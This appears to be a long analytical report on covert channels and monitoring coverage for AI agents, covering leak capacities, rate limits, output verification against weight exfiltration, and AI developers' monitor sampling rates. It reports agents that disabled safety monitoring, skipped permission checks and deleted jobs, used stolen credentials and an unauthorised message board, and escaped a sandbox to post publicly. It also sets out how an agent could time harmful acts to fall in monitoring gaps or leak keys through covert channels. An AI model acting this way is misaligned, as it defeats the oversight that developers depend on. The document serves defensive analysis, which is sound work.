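*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) supported the aim but found the particular thresholds poorly justified, because the harm depends on the data. In one example, a system holds 10,000 classified satellite images and has a channel of 10,000 bits per second. An hour of leaking would release at most 18 images, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would probably notice such long use. In the other, a 64-bit encryption key stays in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per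 second, which the guideline would ignore, could leak the whole key in under 11 minutes.

Channels also vary widely in capacity within one system. Gligor calculated about 48 bits per second for one channel in a secure version of Unix and about half a bit per second for another. Countermeasures often leave a usable channel. Adding decoy processes can remove up to about 75% of a typical channel's capacity, which would cut 48 bits per second to 12, still enough to leak a 256-bit key in about 21 seconds.

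Even with full-coverage observability, a leaked message may be unreadable in the log. Gligor notes that auditors generally can't recover what a sender leaked, because the sender can encrypt it first. They may also be unable to tell use of a channel from ordinary activity, and some channels are impractical to audit at all.

### Six effects of an unwatched channel

A defender can plan by asking what a channel would let a model do, even without knowing every technique. The capacities below are rough minimums for the company with 1,000 agents.

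| Effect | Capacity needed | How long it lasts | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending information out | 256 bits for a key; 16 trillion for two terabytes of weights | Nobody can recall it, but a replaced key stops working | Rate limits for bulk data; keys kept outside the sandbox |
| Receiving information | 4 bits to choose among 16 prepared plans; kilobytes for new instructions | Until the task ends, unless the agent can store it | Fixed inputs and a fresh sandbox for each task |
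| Coordinating with other agents | 10 bits to single out one agent in 1,000 | While the agents run or their shared storage survives | Separate storage and machines |
| Gaining computing power | Kilobytes for a job request | Until somebody stops the job and closes the account | Quotas, and checks of usage against approved jobs |
| Leaving code or instructions that act later | One line to a few kilobytes | Beyond the life of the sandbox, and perhaps of the model | Review before merging, and records of each file's origin |
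| Changing the oversight itself | 1 bit for a single setting | Until somebody notices and restores it | Permissions no agent holds, a second approver and test alerts |

Only bulk theft requires a channel that can carry a lot of data, so limiting traffic volume does almost nothing to prevent the other effects, several of which could do as much damage.

Lampson considered only information going out, but Gligor shows that information coming in can matter just as much. In his example, an untrusted user sends a hidden signal to a corrupted accounting program, which then prints cheques it shouldn't. A hostile model could have its plans ready and need only a signal to begin. Lampson's requirement that a confined program remember nothing between calls is a partial defence, because an agent in a fresh sandbox can't act on a signal that an earlier task received.

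Coordination also needs little channel capacity, and copies of one model might need even less than the table indicates if they can predict one another's choices. Giving each group of tasks its own machines removes the channels that depend on shared machines. But, as Gligor explains for processors, some computing capacity then sits idle whenever the waiting tasks belong to different groups.

An agent that wanted to run a copy of itself outside the company would first have to get the weights out. To run one inside the company, it might need only a short job request, because the weights are already on the servers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists self-exfiltration and a persistent rogue deployment inside the company as separate pathways to harm. Limits on outgoing traffic don't affect an internal deployment, but the deployment needs computing power, which is hard to use unnoticed. Eight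 processors running for a week use 1,344 processor-hours, which the company can compare with its list of approved jobs.

Planted code probably has the most lasting effect for its size. Anthropic lists two further pathways of this kind, poisoned training data and backdoors that help future misaligned models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. A ten-kilobyte change takes less than a tenth of a second to send at 1 megabit per second. It also travels through a legitimate channel, so the defence depends on how well reviewers judge it.

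From May 2025 to April 2026, a mistaken setting at Anthropic switched off the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests in all traffic from the company's human-feedback contractors. It also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* puts the gap at about 133 million exchanges. Nobody has suggested that a model caused it, but a model able to change that one setting could have created the same gap. Anthropic could check for harm afterwards only because it had kept transcripts separately, and it found no evidence of concerning misuse.

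### What a rate limit protects

A rate limit protects information in proportion to its size, because larger transfers take longer. At 10 megabits per second, two terabytes of weights (1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits) take 1.6 million seconds to transfer, or about 18.5 days.

| What leaves | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two terabytes of model weights | 18.5 days | 185 days | About 500,000 years |
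| 10,000 transcripts of 100 kilobytes each | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | About 250 years |
| A message of 200 characters | Under a millisecond | Under 2 milliseconds | 27 minutes |
| A 256-bit key | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond | About 4 minutes |

Anthropic relies on this difference. Its February report describes network controls that limit how fast data can leave sensitive environments, so that stealing multi-terabyte weights takes longer and is easier to detect. At 1 megabit per second, the security team would have half a year to notice, and the stolen model might be out of date before the thief had all of it. Limiting the transfer rate is a good defence against bulk theft because it works even if nobody can recognise the stolen data.

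But Anthropic does not publish the rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay would be days or months. The company also says its protections for these weights do not cover state attackers or sophisticated insiders, which include anyone with persistent access to systems that process the weights. An agent that had taken over such a system would have much the same access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still lists the egress limits among ten security controls. It notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten, but does not identify which six.

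The limit must also apply to total traffic. If each of the 1,000 sandboxes could send 1 megabit per second and the agents divided the weights among themselves, they could send out all the weights in about four and a half hours instead of 185 days.

A thief may not need the weights to copy some of a model's abilities. Transcripts like those in the table can be used to train another model, which is called distillation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* defines a successful distillation attack as one that involves roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and a real improvement in high-risk abilities. At an assumed 100 kilobytes each, 10,000 transcripts are a two-thousandth of the size of the weights.

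A rate limit would have to be very strict to protect keys. If the company replaced a 256-bit key every eight hours, it would have to hold the total leak below about 0.009 bits per second, or one bit every two minutes, to keep the whole key from escaping before it was replaced. A connection limited to 1 megabit per second is more than 100 million times too fast. Keeping the key outside the sandbox, as Anthropic advises its testers to do, is much more practical.

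### Verifying the model's output

The model service has to return text, so the company can slow this channel but can't close it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has taken over the servers that run a model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. The paper's defence relies on the model's output being largely repeatable. A model chooses each token partly at random, but software generates the randomness from a starting number called a seed. A second server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore choose almost the same tokens.

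In their design, a gateway records every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated verification server re-runs a random sample and flags tokens that it would have been unlikely to produce. Rounding differences between machines cause some mismatches even without tampering, and they found that about 2% of tokens could reasonably have come out differently. They then calculated the most information an attacker could hide while staying within this normal variation.

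On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, verification cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, which would make theft more than 200 times slower. At the assumed traffic level, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. Checking an answer is also cheaper than generating it, because the verifier can process all the tokens in parallel.

The verifier needs to read only a small sample to catch bulk theft. If the service sends a terabyte of text a day in two-kilobyte messages, it sends 500 million messages. If 1% of them carry stolen data, a random sample of 0.02% of the day's messages will include about 1,000 of these on average. But if the only stolen data is a key in a single message, the same sample has a 1 in 5,000 chance of including that message.

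The false-positive rate is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. If the rate is per token, which is how the classifier works, an honest 500-token answer would contain up to five flagged tokens on average at the first rate. At 0.01%, only about one answer in 20 would contain any.

A follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), found that the difficulty is in combining the flags. It turned the 2025 classifier into an alarm that sounds at the first token rated dangerous. Against a basic attack, the alarm missed the attacker every time on all four models tested, and it went off on every stream of honest answers. The 2025 researchers had deliberately left open how to combine evidence across tokens, so this result is evidence against one simple way of using their classifier,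 not against their limit on hidden information.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built a monitor that adds up weak evidence across many answers. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as normal traffic resembles the traffic used to calibrate it. It caught the basic attack in all 1,000 simulated streams for each model, typically within 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. A better-informed attacker who sent information more slowly often escaped. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the main 2025 result, the monitor missed this attacker over 250 answers at every rate tested, up to about 0.03 bits per token.

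That rate is too slow to threaten model weights but fast enough to leak keys. Leaking two terabytes of weights would take about 530 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes a token, a service that sends a terabyte of text a day would need nearly six years, even if every answer carried stolen data. A 256-bit key would take about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of the average length in the study. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that such rates may be slow enough to guard against bulk theft but do not prevent the theft of small secrets.

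Output verification also has a limit that matters more for AI control than for ordinary security. It detects tampering with the process that turns a model's calculations into text, but it can miss a message that the model itself puts in its answer, because an honest re-run can produce the same message. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't cover a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. An agent normally can't read its own weights, so stealing them would probably require access to the servers, where verification does help. But if a key appears in the agent's prompt, the agent can pass it on without tampering with anything.

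The measured reduction applies only to this channel. The 2025 calculation assumes the attacker has no side channels, can't alter the logs or the verifier, and can't predict which answers the verifier will check. It leaves out the covert channels that Lampson described, so the company would have to limit those separately.

### An open channel is not yet a leak

A channel does harm only if a model finds it, tries to use it, and can control it well enough to send a signal that somebody or something is ready to receive. A list of open channels therefore overstates the immediate danger. Gligor thought attackers were less likely to use some fast channels than slower ones, because other activity on the machine makes those fast channels hard to control.

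The incidents of 2026 give only a rough idea of how often models try. Anthropic found three incidents of unauthorised access in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 47,000. But most of those runs may have had no open connection. If only 1% had one, the rate among those runs would be about one in 470. Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered, or whether it could now rule out other incidents.

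The UK AI Security Institute's tests produced a much higher figure. The institute ran one challenge 122 times with deliberate internet access, and models acted against real targets in ten runs, or about 8%. The runs involved several models, and the 19 unauthorised actions came from models running without their normal safeguards. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would behave when speeding up a data-loading routine. But it shows that when the task encourages hacking, the share of runs in which models misuse an open path can be far from negligible.

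These models also used an ordinary internet connection, which takes much less skill than a covert channel. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* similarly notes that a malicious human user with a high clearance doesn't need a covert channel to compromise secret data. In the running example, the four-megabyte test file that the agent submitted to the repository could hold 125,000 keys. The company should inspect what leaves through its legitimate channels before it addresses covert channels that leak a few bits per second on a shared machine. That order would change if the legitimate channels became hard to misuse, or if models became much better at using the covert ones.

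### Measuring the capacity that remains

The company still needs to measure how much information a capable model can move when every defence is running. Gligor's guide requires measurements at this stage because earlier estimates describe the channel before anyone has tried to limit it. The company could place a random string in a test sandbox, ask an agent to get it to a receiver outside, and count how many bits arrived correctly and how many arrived before an alarm. A random string suits this test because the receiver has almost no chance of guessing it, which is also why Rinberg and colleagues use one in their formal definition of theft.

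The test should cover all channels together, because fifty channels of 0.02 bits per second would each fall below the old threshold for auditing but could together carry 1 bit per second. Separate trials could test effects that need hardly any capacity, such as one agent passing ten bits to another or changing a dummy monitoring setting.

This kind of result is a lower bound, because a better agent might find more. Engineers can calculate an upper bound for each channel they know about, but not for channels they have missed. The company would have to repeat the test after each major change to the system, since a redesign can open new channels.

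Suppose that successive generations of capable agents, given time to prepare and a waiting receiver, never moved more than 0.001 bits per second out of the whole cluster. That is about 86 bits a day, so a 256-bit key that the company replaced daily would be reasonably safe. If the agents could move 1 bit per second without triggering an alarm, they could send more than 300 such keys a day, and the company would have to assume that any short secret an agent can read may leak.

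## How complete monitoring is in practice

Anthropic plans to build something close to full-coverage observability. It intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI models search them for problems by the time AI doubles the pace of AI progress, which is a threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic calls this an "eyes on everything" state. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the plan from the company's August 2026 risk report and judges that Anthropic is not close to achieving it.

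Outsiders can't judge even roughly how complete most developers' monitoring is. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about their offline monitoring. Anthropic has given the more detailed figures, and outside researchers have measured part of OpenAI's coverage.

### What Anthropic's monitors read

Anthropic runs two Claude models as offline monitors over its internal traffic. One reads only completions, the text a model produces. The other also reads the prompt, so it has the context in which the model acted. The table gives their sampling rates as of July 15, 2026, which thezvi quotes from Anthropic's report. "Extended thinking" means the model wrote out a chain of thought.

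| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from the most common agent scaffolds | Completion | All |
| Other completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Completion | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a serious effect, from the most common coding scaffolds | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
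| All traffic | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, not consistently |

These classes overlap, and the second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that roughly half of the tokens from agent scaffolds reach the second monitor at some point, presumably because each new prompt repeats much of the task's history. Coverage is therefore fairly good for ordinary coding work, and the very low rates apply mainly to agents in unusual scaffolds.

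The rates also cover only "most" internal users. Anthropic excludes some non-coding use, most of which it logs without monitoring. It also excludes steps in which the model calls no tool, reasoning that they can't be dangerous. thezvi objects that a model could use those steps to plan, or to talk its user into something. A small random sample of all traffic would address this objection, but the only such sample, listed in the last row of the table, doesn't run consistently.

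The commentary claims that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all fell in the 0.2% class. This is doubtful because the UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and the incidents that Anthropic reported in July happened in a third party's environment. Anthropic says that third-party evaluations were the main thing its monitoring work had missed.

In April, Anthropic said it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. At the end of August it extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, but it gave no new sampling rates. Without those rates the change is hard to judge, because reading 0.2% of that traffic would add very little coverage and reading 25% would add a lot.

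### Two failures of coverage

Even a 100% sampling rate misses traffic that is outside the pool being sampled. For example, Anthropic was not monitoring the agents that deleted jobs on one of its sensitive clusters. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored had given an agent an open-ended task on the cluster. Outdated instructions led that agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and these were also unmonitored.

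Anthropic found out that agents had skipped permission checks only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. If that agent had quietly copied a file instead, the company might never have known. Anthropic has since added blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Its offline monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive clusters.

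The other failure was the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant only for internal use had reached the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models' answers. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to those platforms. Because the setting also switched off the record of flags, anyone checking that record could not have told an outage from an absence of dangerous requests.

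When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw out harmful answers. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

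These figures suggest that counting each platform's flags every week would be a simple way to notice such a gap. The 1,197 flags over about 335 days average roughly 25 a week. If the live classifiers would have flagged at a similar rate, the weekly count would have been zero when staff should have expected dozens. Because red-teaming comes in bursts, one week without flags would have been weak evidence of a gap, but a whole quarter without any would have been very hard to explain otherwise.

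Anthropic concluded that it probably has other problems of this kind that it doesn't know about. Its February risk report left out the feedback platforms, so even 100% measured coverage of everything in that report would have missed the gap. The company has since raised its rating of the risk as of February from very low to low. An outside tip alerted the company to another problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors had used an API key to reach models outside their assigned work.

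### What a sampling rate buys

Where Anthropic does sample, its chance of catching a misbehaving agent depends on how often the agent misbehaves. If a monitor reads a random share *s* of all actions and has recall *r*, each harmful act has a chance of *sr* of raising a flag, so for *n* harmful acts:

P(at least one flag) = 1 − (1 − *sr*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The next table applies this to Anthropic's rates, with an assumed recall of 80%.

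| Share read | One harmful act | 100 harmful acts | Acts needed for a 90% chance | Average acts up to the first flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | Almost certain | 2 | 1.25 |
| 25% | 20% | Almost certain | 11 | 5 |
| 5% | 4% | 98% | 57 | 25 |
| 0.2% | 0.16% | 15% | About 1,440 | 625 |
| 0.02% | 0.016% | 1.6% | About 14,400 | 6,250 |

Reading a quarter of the traffic is enough to catch all but the briefest misbehaviour. If the monitor read only 0.2% of it, an agent would commit 625 harmful acts on average before the monitor flagged one, and most kinds of serious harm take far fewer steps.

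A recall of 80% may also be too high, because the formula needs the recall of the whole process, not just its first stage. Anthropic filters its monitors' flags before people read them. According to thezvi, this filter cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the true positives. If the filter kept 40% of true positives, recall would fall from 80% to 32%, and at a sampling rate of 0.2% it would take about 3,600 acts to reach a 90% chance of a flag.

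The formula also assumes that each act is sampled independently and that missing one act doesn't make the monitor more likely to miss the next. Real monitors can break both assumptions. If a monitor samples 0.2% of whole runs, and an agent commits all 100 of its harmful acts in one run, the chance of a flag is 0.2%, not 15%.

Misses are also correlated. Suppose the monitor can detect 80% of the kinds of harmful act and never flags the rest, and an agent repeats a single kind. The chance of a flag after 1,440 acts is about 76%, compared with 90% from the formula, and it never rises above 80% however long the agent continues.

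The assumption fails most seriously when an agent can tell what the monitor reads. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in the monitor's coverage, and that the company's system offers some simple ways to disable monitoring. When Anthropic asked its recent models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, they didn't mention these. This is mildly reassuring about present models, although a model that planned to use a weakness would have a reason to leave it out. Agents can also create gaps themselves. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that OpenAI's agents disabled safety monitoring during routine coding tasks.

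As a remedy, thezvi proposes giving the monitor a small, truly random chance of reading any output, however harmless it seems. If the monitor read 1% of all outputs and flagged 80% of the harmful ones it read, it would take 287 harmful acts to reach a 90% chance of at least one flag. This is weak protection against a short attack, but it would leave no place where an agent could act indefinitely without risk of detection. Anthropic would probably gain more from this minimum level of random monitoring than from further improving its coverage of common scaffolds.

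### Whether small gaps compound

*The Two Boundaries* (April 2026) argues that even 99% coverage is inadequate, because gaps compound over a long series of actions. If a monitor has a 99% chance of reading each action in a 500-action task, the chance that it reads all of them is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%, and on average it will miss five.

A defender needs to flag only one harmful act to catch a campaign. With 99% coverage and 80% recall, a campaign of three harmful acts has a 99% chance of being flagged at least once. In a campaign of 50 acts, the monitor could miss five and still flag the other 45. The outsiders who studied OpenAI's July incident lacked data on about 10% of the agents' activity, but they could still work out how the agents had cooperated.

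The argument works much better for a single irreversible act, such as sending a key to an outsider. An organisation whose agents take 500 such actions should expect five to go unread. Even an offline monitor that covered them all would read the record too late to stop them, so the blocking monitor's coverage is what matters for these acts.

A random 1% gap in coverage matters less than imperfect recall. If a monitor catches 80% of the harmful acts it reads, one harmful act has a 20% chance of escaping when the monitor reads everything and a 20.8% chance when it reads 99%. Raising recall to 90% would reduce the chance of escape about twelve times as much as closing the gap. But the gap matters more than recall if the agent knows where it is, because the agent can then put its one harmful act where no monitor will read it.

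Gaps also matter more when an investigator has to link many records. With 99% coverage, an explanation that depends on three records will have all of them about 97% of the time, which is good enough for most purposes. One that depends on 50 records will have all of them only about 61% of the time. So 99% is a reasonable target for detecting campaigns and for most investigations, but a poor one for payments, messages and disclosures, where the company should require every action to pass through a gate.

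### What outsiders found

OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its traffic. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), the two could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen of the company's researchers and engineers. They mainly wanted to estimate what fraction of agents' model use OpenAI monitored and to find out whether agents could disable the system.

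They estimated that 75% to 94% of one large class of traffic was eligible for monitoring, but news reports differ on what that class was. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) applies the figure to all internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, limits it to traffic through the Responses API, OpenAI's interface for software to call its models. Cross gives a separate figure of 99.2% for internal traffic from Codex.

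By Cross's account, the gap was about 8 to 31 times as wide in API traffic as in Codex. This pattern is much like Anthropic's, with good coverage of the standard coding tool and weaker coverage of everything else. It may also explain most of the difference from OpenAI's own figure, if the company mainly counted traffic from its standard tools. Eligibility is only an upper limit on coverage, since a monitor may not read everything it is allowed to read.

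The width of the range also suggests that OpenAI could not count this traffic directly. Two specialists with three weeks and deep access could not say whether its monitoring left out 6% of the traffic or 25%, and Cross describes substantial uncertainty even about those limits.

The testers also found ways agents could in principle have hidden some of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this. The exercise covered the system as of July 21, before OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident, so current coverage may be better. The full findings are in a 61-page report that only OpenAI's staff have received.

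A METR staff member had done a similar three-week test at Anthropic in February and March, and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. None were as severe as the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. At first thezvi took this as good news, then realised it also meant the known weaknesses were worse than anything the test had found.

METR's October review of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was less extensive and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

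*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that only its unredacted version describes the specific weaknesses of the monitoring. The monitoring is therefore probably somewhat worse than one would conclude from the published sampling rates alone.

Later reviewers should have better access. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six people from METR nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

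### How to account for coverage

A coverage percentage means little until the company states what it is a percentage of. A declared scope lists the models, users, tools, types of work and dates that a figure includes, and states whether it counts tokens, tool calls or whole runs. The unit can change the result a lot. If 99 runs of 10 actions each are monitored and one run of 9,010 actions is not, coverage is 99% of runs but only 9.9% of actions. Rep. Casar's office in effect requested a declared scope from Anthropic when it asked which period, models and types of evaluation the company's 141,006 reviewed runs covered.

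The company should also distinguish compulsory from best-effort routing. Routing is compulsory if an agent can't act without passing through the system that records it, as when the model service logs every request before it answers. Best-effort routing depends on somebody remembering to install a sensor, choose the right tool or leave a setting alone. Both of Anthropic's failures happened under best-effort routing. Coverage of 98% under compulsory routing may be safer than 99.5% under best-effort routing, because best-effort coverage can fall the next time somebody copies an old set of instructions.

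Actions outside the monitoring scope should count as unknown. Suppose the company in the running example monitors 94% of its agents' actions and finds two incidents. It might estimate 2.1 incidents in total, but this assumes that the other 6% of actions resemble the rest. Actions usually go unmonitored for a reason, such as an unusual scaffold or an exempt employee, and the same reason may make them riskier. The company can truthfully report two incidents among the actions it monitors and an unknown number among the others.

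The company can find out how much is missing by comparing its records with counts that other systems keep for other purposes. Billing systems count requests to work out what the company owes. The scheduler, the program that starts jobs, counts sandboxes to find machines for them. One day's comparison for the company's 1,000 agents might look like this.

| Channel | Count from a separate source | Matching records in the log store | Missing |
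|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | 2,000,000 requests in the billing system | 1,996,000 | 0.2% |
| Hosts | 1,000 sandboxes in the scheduler's list | 988 | 1.2% |
| Package mirror | 144,000 connections counted by network equipment | 144,000 | None found |
| Code repository | 1,000 changes submitted by agents | 970 with a known task number | 3% |
| Hardware that sandboxes share | None | None | Unknown |

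The 12 sandboxes that sent no records are more urgent than the 30 code changes that lack a task number. Someone can still read those changes in the repository, but nobody knows what happened in the sandboxes. Staff should compare lists of names as well as totals, because 12 duplicate records would offset 12 missing ones in the total.

A comparison like this could have revealed Anthropic's unmonitored agents before one of them deleted anything. Their jobs ran on a shared cluster, and every request they made ran on the company's model servers. If either system kept its own count, the comparison would have shown that some jobs or requests had no matching transcript. Someone would still have had to make the comparison regularly and investigate the differences.

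Sometimes no trustworthy total exists. Suppose the company's employees also run agents on their laptops, and nobody knows how many. The model service's log lists 190 of these agents, security software on the laptops lists 180, and 171 appear on both lists. The security software has found 90% of the agents in the model service's log. If it has also found 90% of all the agents, there are 200 in total. The two lists together contain 199, so about one agent is missing from both.

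Biologists use this method to count wild animals. It works only if an agent's absence from one list is unrelated to its absence from the other. If 50 employees run agents on personal laptops through an outside account, those agents appear on neither list, and the estimate stays at 200.

GovAI criticises a figure from OpenAI for the same reason. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour, which a monitor would also catch easily. The monitor could therefore miss subtler misbehaviour even though the laptop calculation would put its misses at zero. The company could get a better estimate by planting test records of varying difficulty in every channel and counting how many reach the log store and how many the monitor flags.

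### What developers would have to publish

GovAI asks companies to report the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment. This would be a large improvement on a single average, but the company alone would still determine the total. Each figure would be much more convincing if the company also reported an independent count of the total, such as the number of requests in its billing system, and the share of traffic that must pass through the chokepoint.

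Companies would also have to list what they exclude, and state how long each known gap lasted and how they discovered it. A record showing that automatic comparisons closed gaps within a day would be good evidence that the system works. So far, Anthropic's record includes an eleven-month gap and a group of agents that the company noticed because of the damage they did.

Publishing totals and sampling rates would do little to help a hostile model, because they don't show how to avoid a monitor. Anthropic withholds its specific weaknesses partly to keep them out of future training data, which is sensible. An assessor with access to the company's systems, like METR's six people at Anthropic, could check the details in private and publish only whether the counts agree.

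If such an assessor found that a developer's records matched independent counts to within 1% in every type of deployment, including evaluations, contractors' platforms and use by staff with special exemptions, that would be the first good evidence that near-complete coverage is achievable. If the gaps outside the standard coding tools stayed between 6% and 25%, the developer would have to keep agents that can do irreversible harm out of those deployments, or make them pass a gate first.

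## Whether more records mean more detection

Records help only if something flags the relevant ones and a person reads them and acts. OpenAI already had records that might have warned it of the July incident, but it searched them for warning signs only afterwards. That search covered the chains of thought in millions of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI learned from it that serious unauthorised sharing of data between agents had risen sharply over one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, and that attempts to probe systems outside the assigned task had also risen.

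### When reading is the limit

Suppose a large company's agents run 100,000 sessions a week, and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor reads every session with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 9 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its 1,009 flags are correct. If the review team can read only 50 flags a week and picks them at random, it should expect to find about 0.45 harmful sessions a week (50 × 9/1,009), and in about 63% of weeks it will find none.

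The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Arrangement | Flags per week | Harmful sessions the team expects to find |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,009 | 0.45 |
| Monitor reads only half the sessions | About 504 | 0.45 |
| Recall rises to 100% | 1,010 | 0.50 |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 109 | 4.1 |
| Team reads 500 flags | 1,009 | 4.5 |

Expanding coverage from half the sessions to all of them doesn't increase detection, because false flags double along with true ones and the team still reads only 50 of them. This assumes the added sessions resemble the others. A developer that extends its monitoring to riskier work would detect more. But a company with an overloaded review team should usually spend additional money on reducing false flags or hiring more reviewers.

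Anthropic's staff reportedly review about 50 trajectories (whole sequences of an agent's actions) by hand each week, so 50 is a realistic number for manual review. How much they find depends almost entirely on how those trajectories are chosen.

### Passing flags through stages

In a staged system, a monitor that is cheap to run selects sessions for a more expensive one to check, and people review only the sessions that both flag. Suppose the second monitor keeps 90% of the true flags in the example and 2% of the false ones. That leaves about 8 harmful sessions and 20 harmless ones, and the team can read all 28.

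Even a poor second stage helps. If Anthropic's filter, which cuts false positives about 185-fold, kept only 40% of the true flags here, the team would receive about nine flags, of which 3.6 would be correct on average. That is eight times what random reading finds. The team could use its 41 spare readings to check a random sample of the discarded flags, which would find a missed attack every four or five weeks and show how many true flags the filter loses.

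Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's July search, which found three incidents, relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. The record of that incident had existed for about seven months, compared with three months for the earliest incident known until then.

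Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. At ten minutes each, a person would have needed about 770 working years to review the 9.2 million.

This is good evidence for keeping broad records, because the search required saved transcripts. But the search was unusually easy, since Anthropic knew what it was looking for and internet access leaves obvious traces, such as web addresses, that a first stage can find. Subtly sabotaged code has no comparable trace for a first stage to find.

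The AI readers in the later stages also make mistakes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, describes one from the outside investigation of the July incident, in which an AI analyst failed to identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as clearly malicious. A second analyst suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", which was the agents' own unauthorised message board. Monitors that receive less information sometimes judge better than those that receive everything.

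Close reading is also expensive. The outside investigators' model usage cost about $300 per transcript. Those transcripts were exceptionally long, but at that price the company in the example would pay $30 million a week to read every session and about $300,000 to read only the flagged ones.

### Half an hour is a long time

OpenAI's August 2026 system follows the same plan. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power at each step. The investigators examine tool actions, any available reasoning and the whole course of activity. The overhead is roughly 20%, though it varies a lot between workloads. At 20%, monitoring 1,000 agents is like running another 200.

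OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could continue for an hour after detection. These time limits only start at detection, so an agent that behaves harmlessly for most of a day and then does something the detectors don't recognise has longer to act.

| Harm | Time it takes | What an alert after 30 minutes can still do |
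|---|---|---|
| Sending out a 256-bit key at 1 megabit per second | Under a millisecond | Prompt staff to replace the key |
| Publishing a message or file | Seconds | Limit how many more people read it |
| Spreading through a company's servers, as at Hugging Face | Just under 13 hours | Prevent most of it |
| Sending out two terabytes of weights at 1 megabit per second | 185 days | Prevent nearly all of it |

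Harms that happen quickly often follow long preparation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI told it to post its results on a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then followed the benchmark's own instructions to submit publicly on GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

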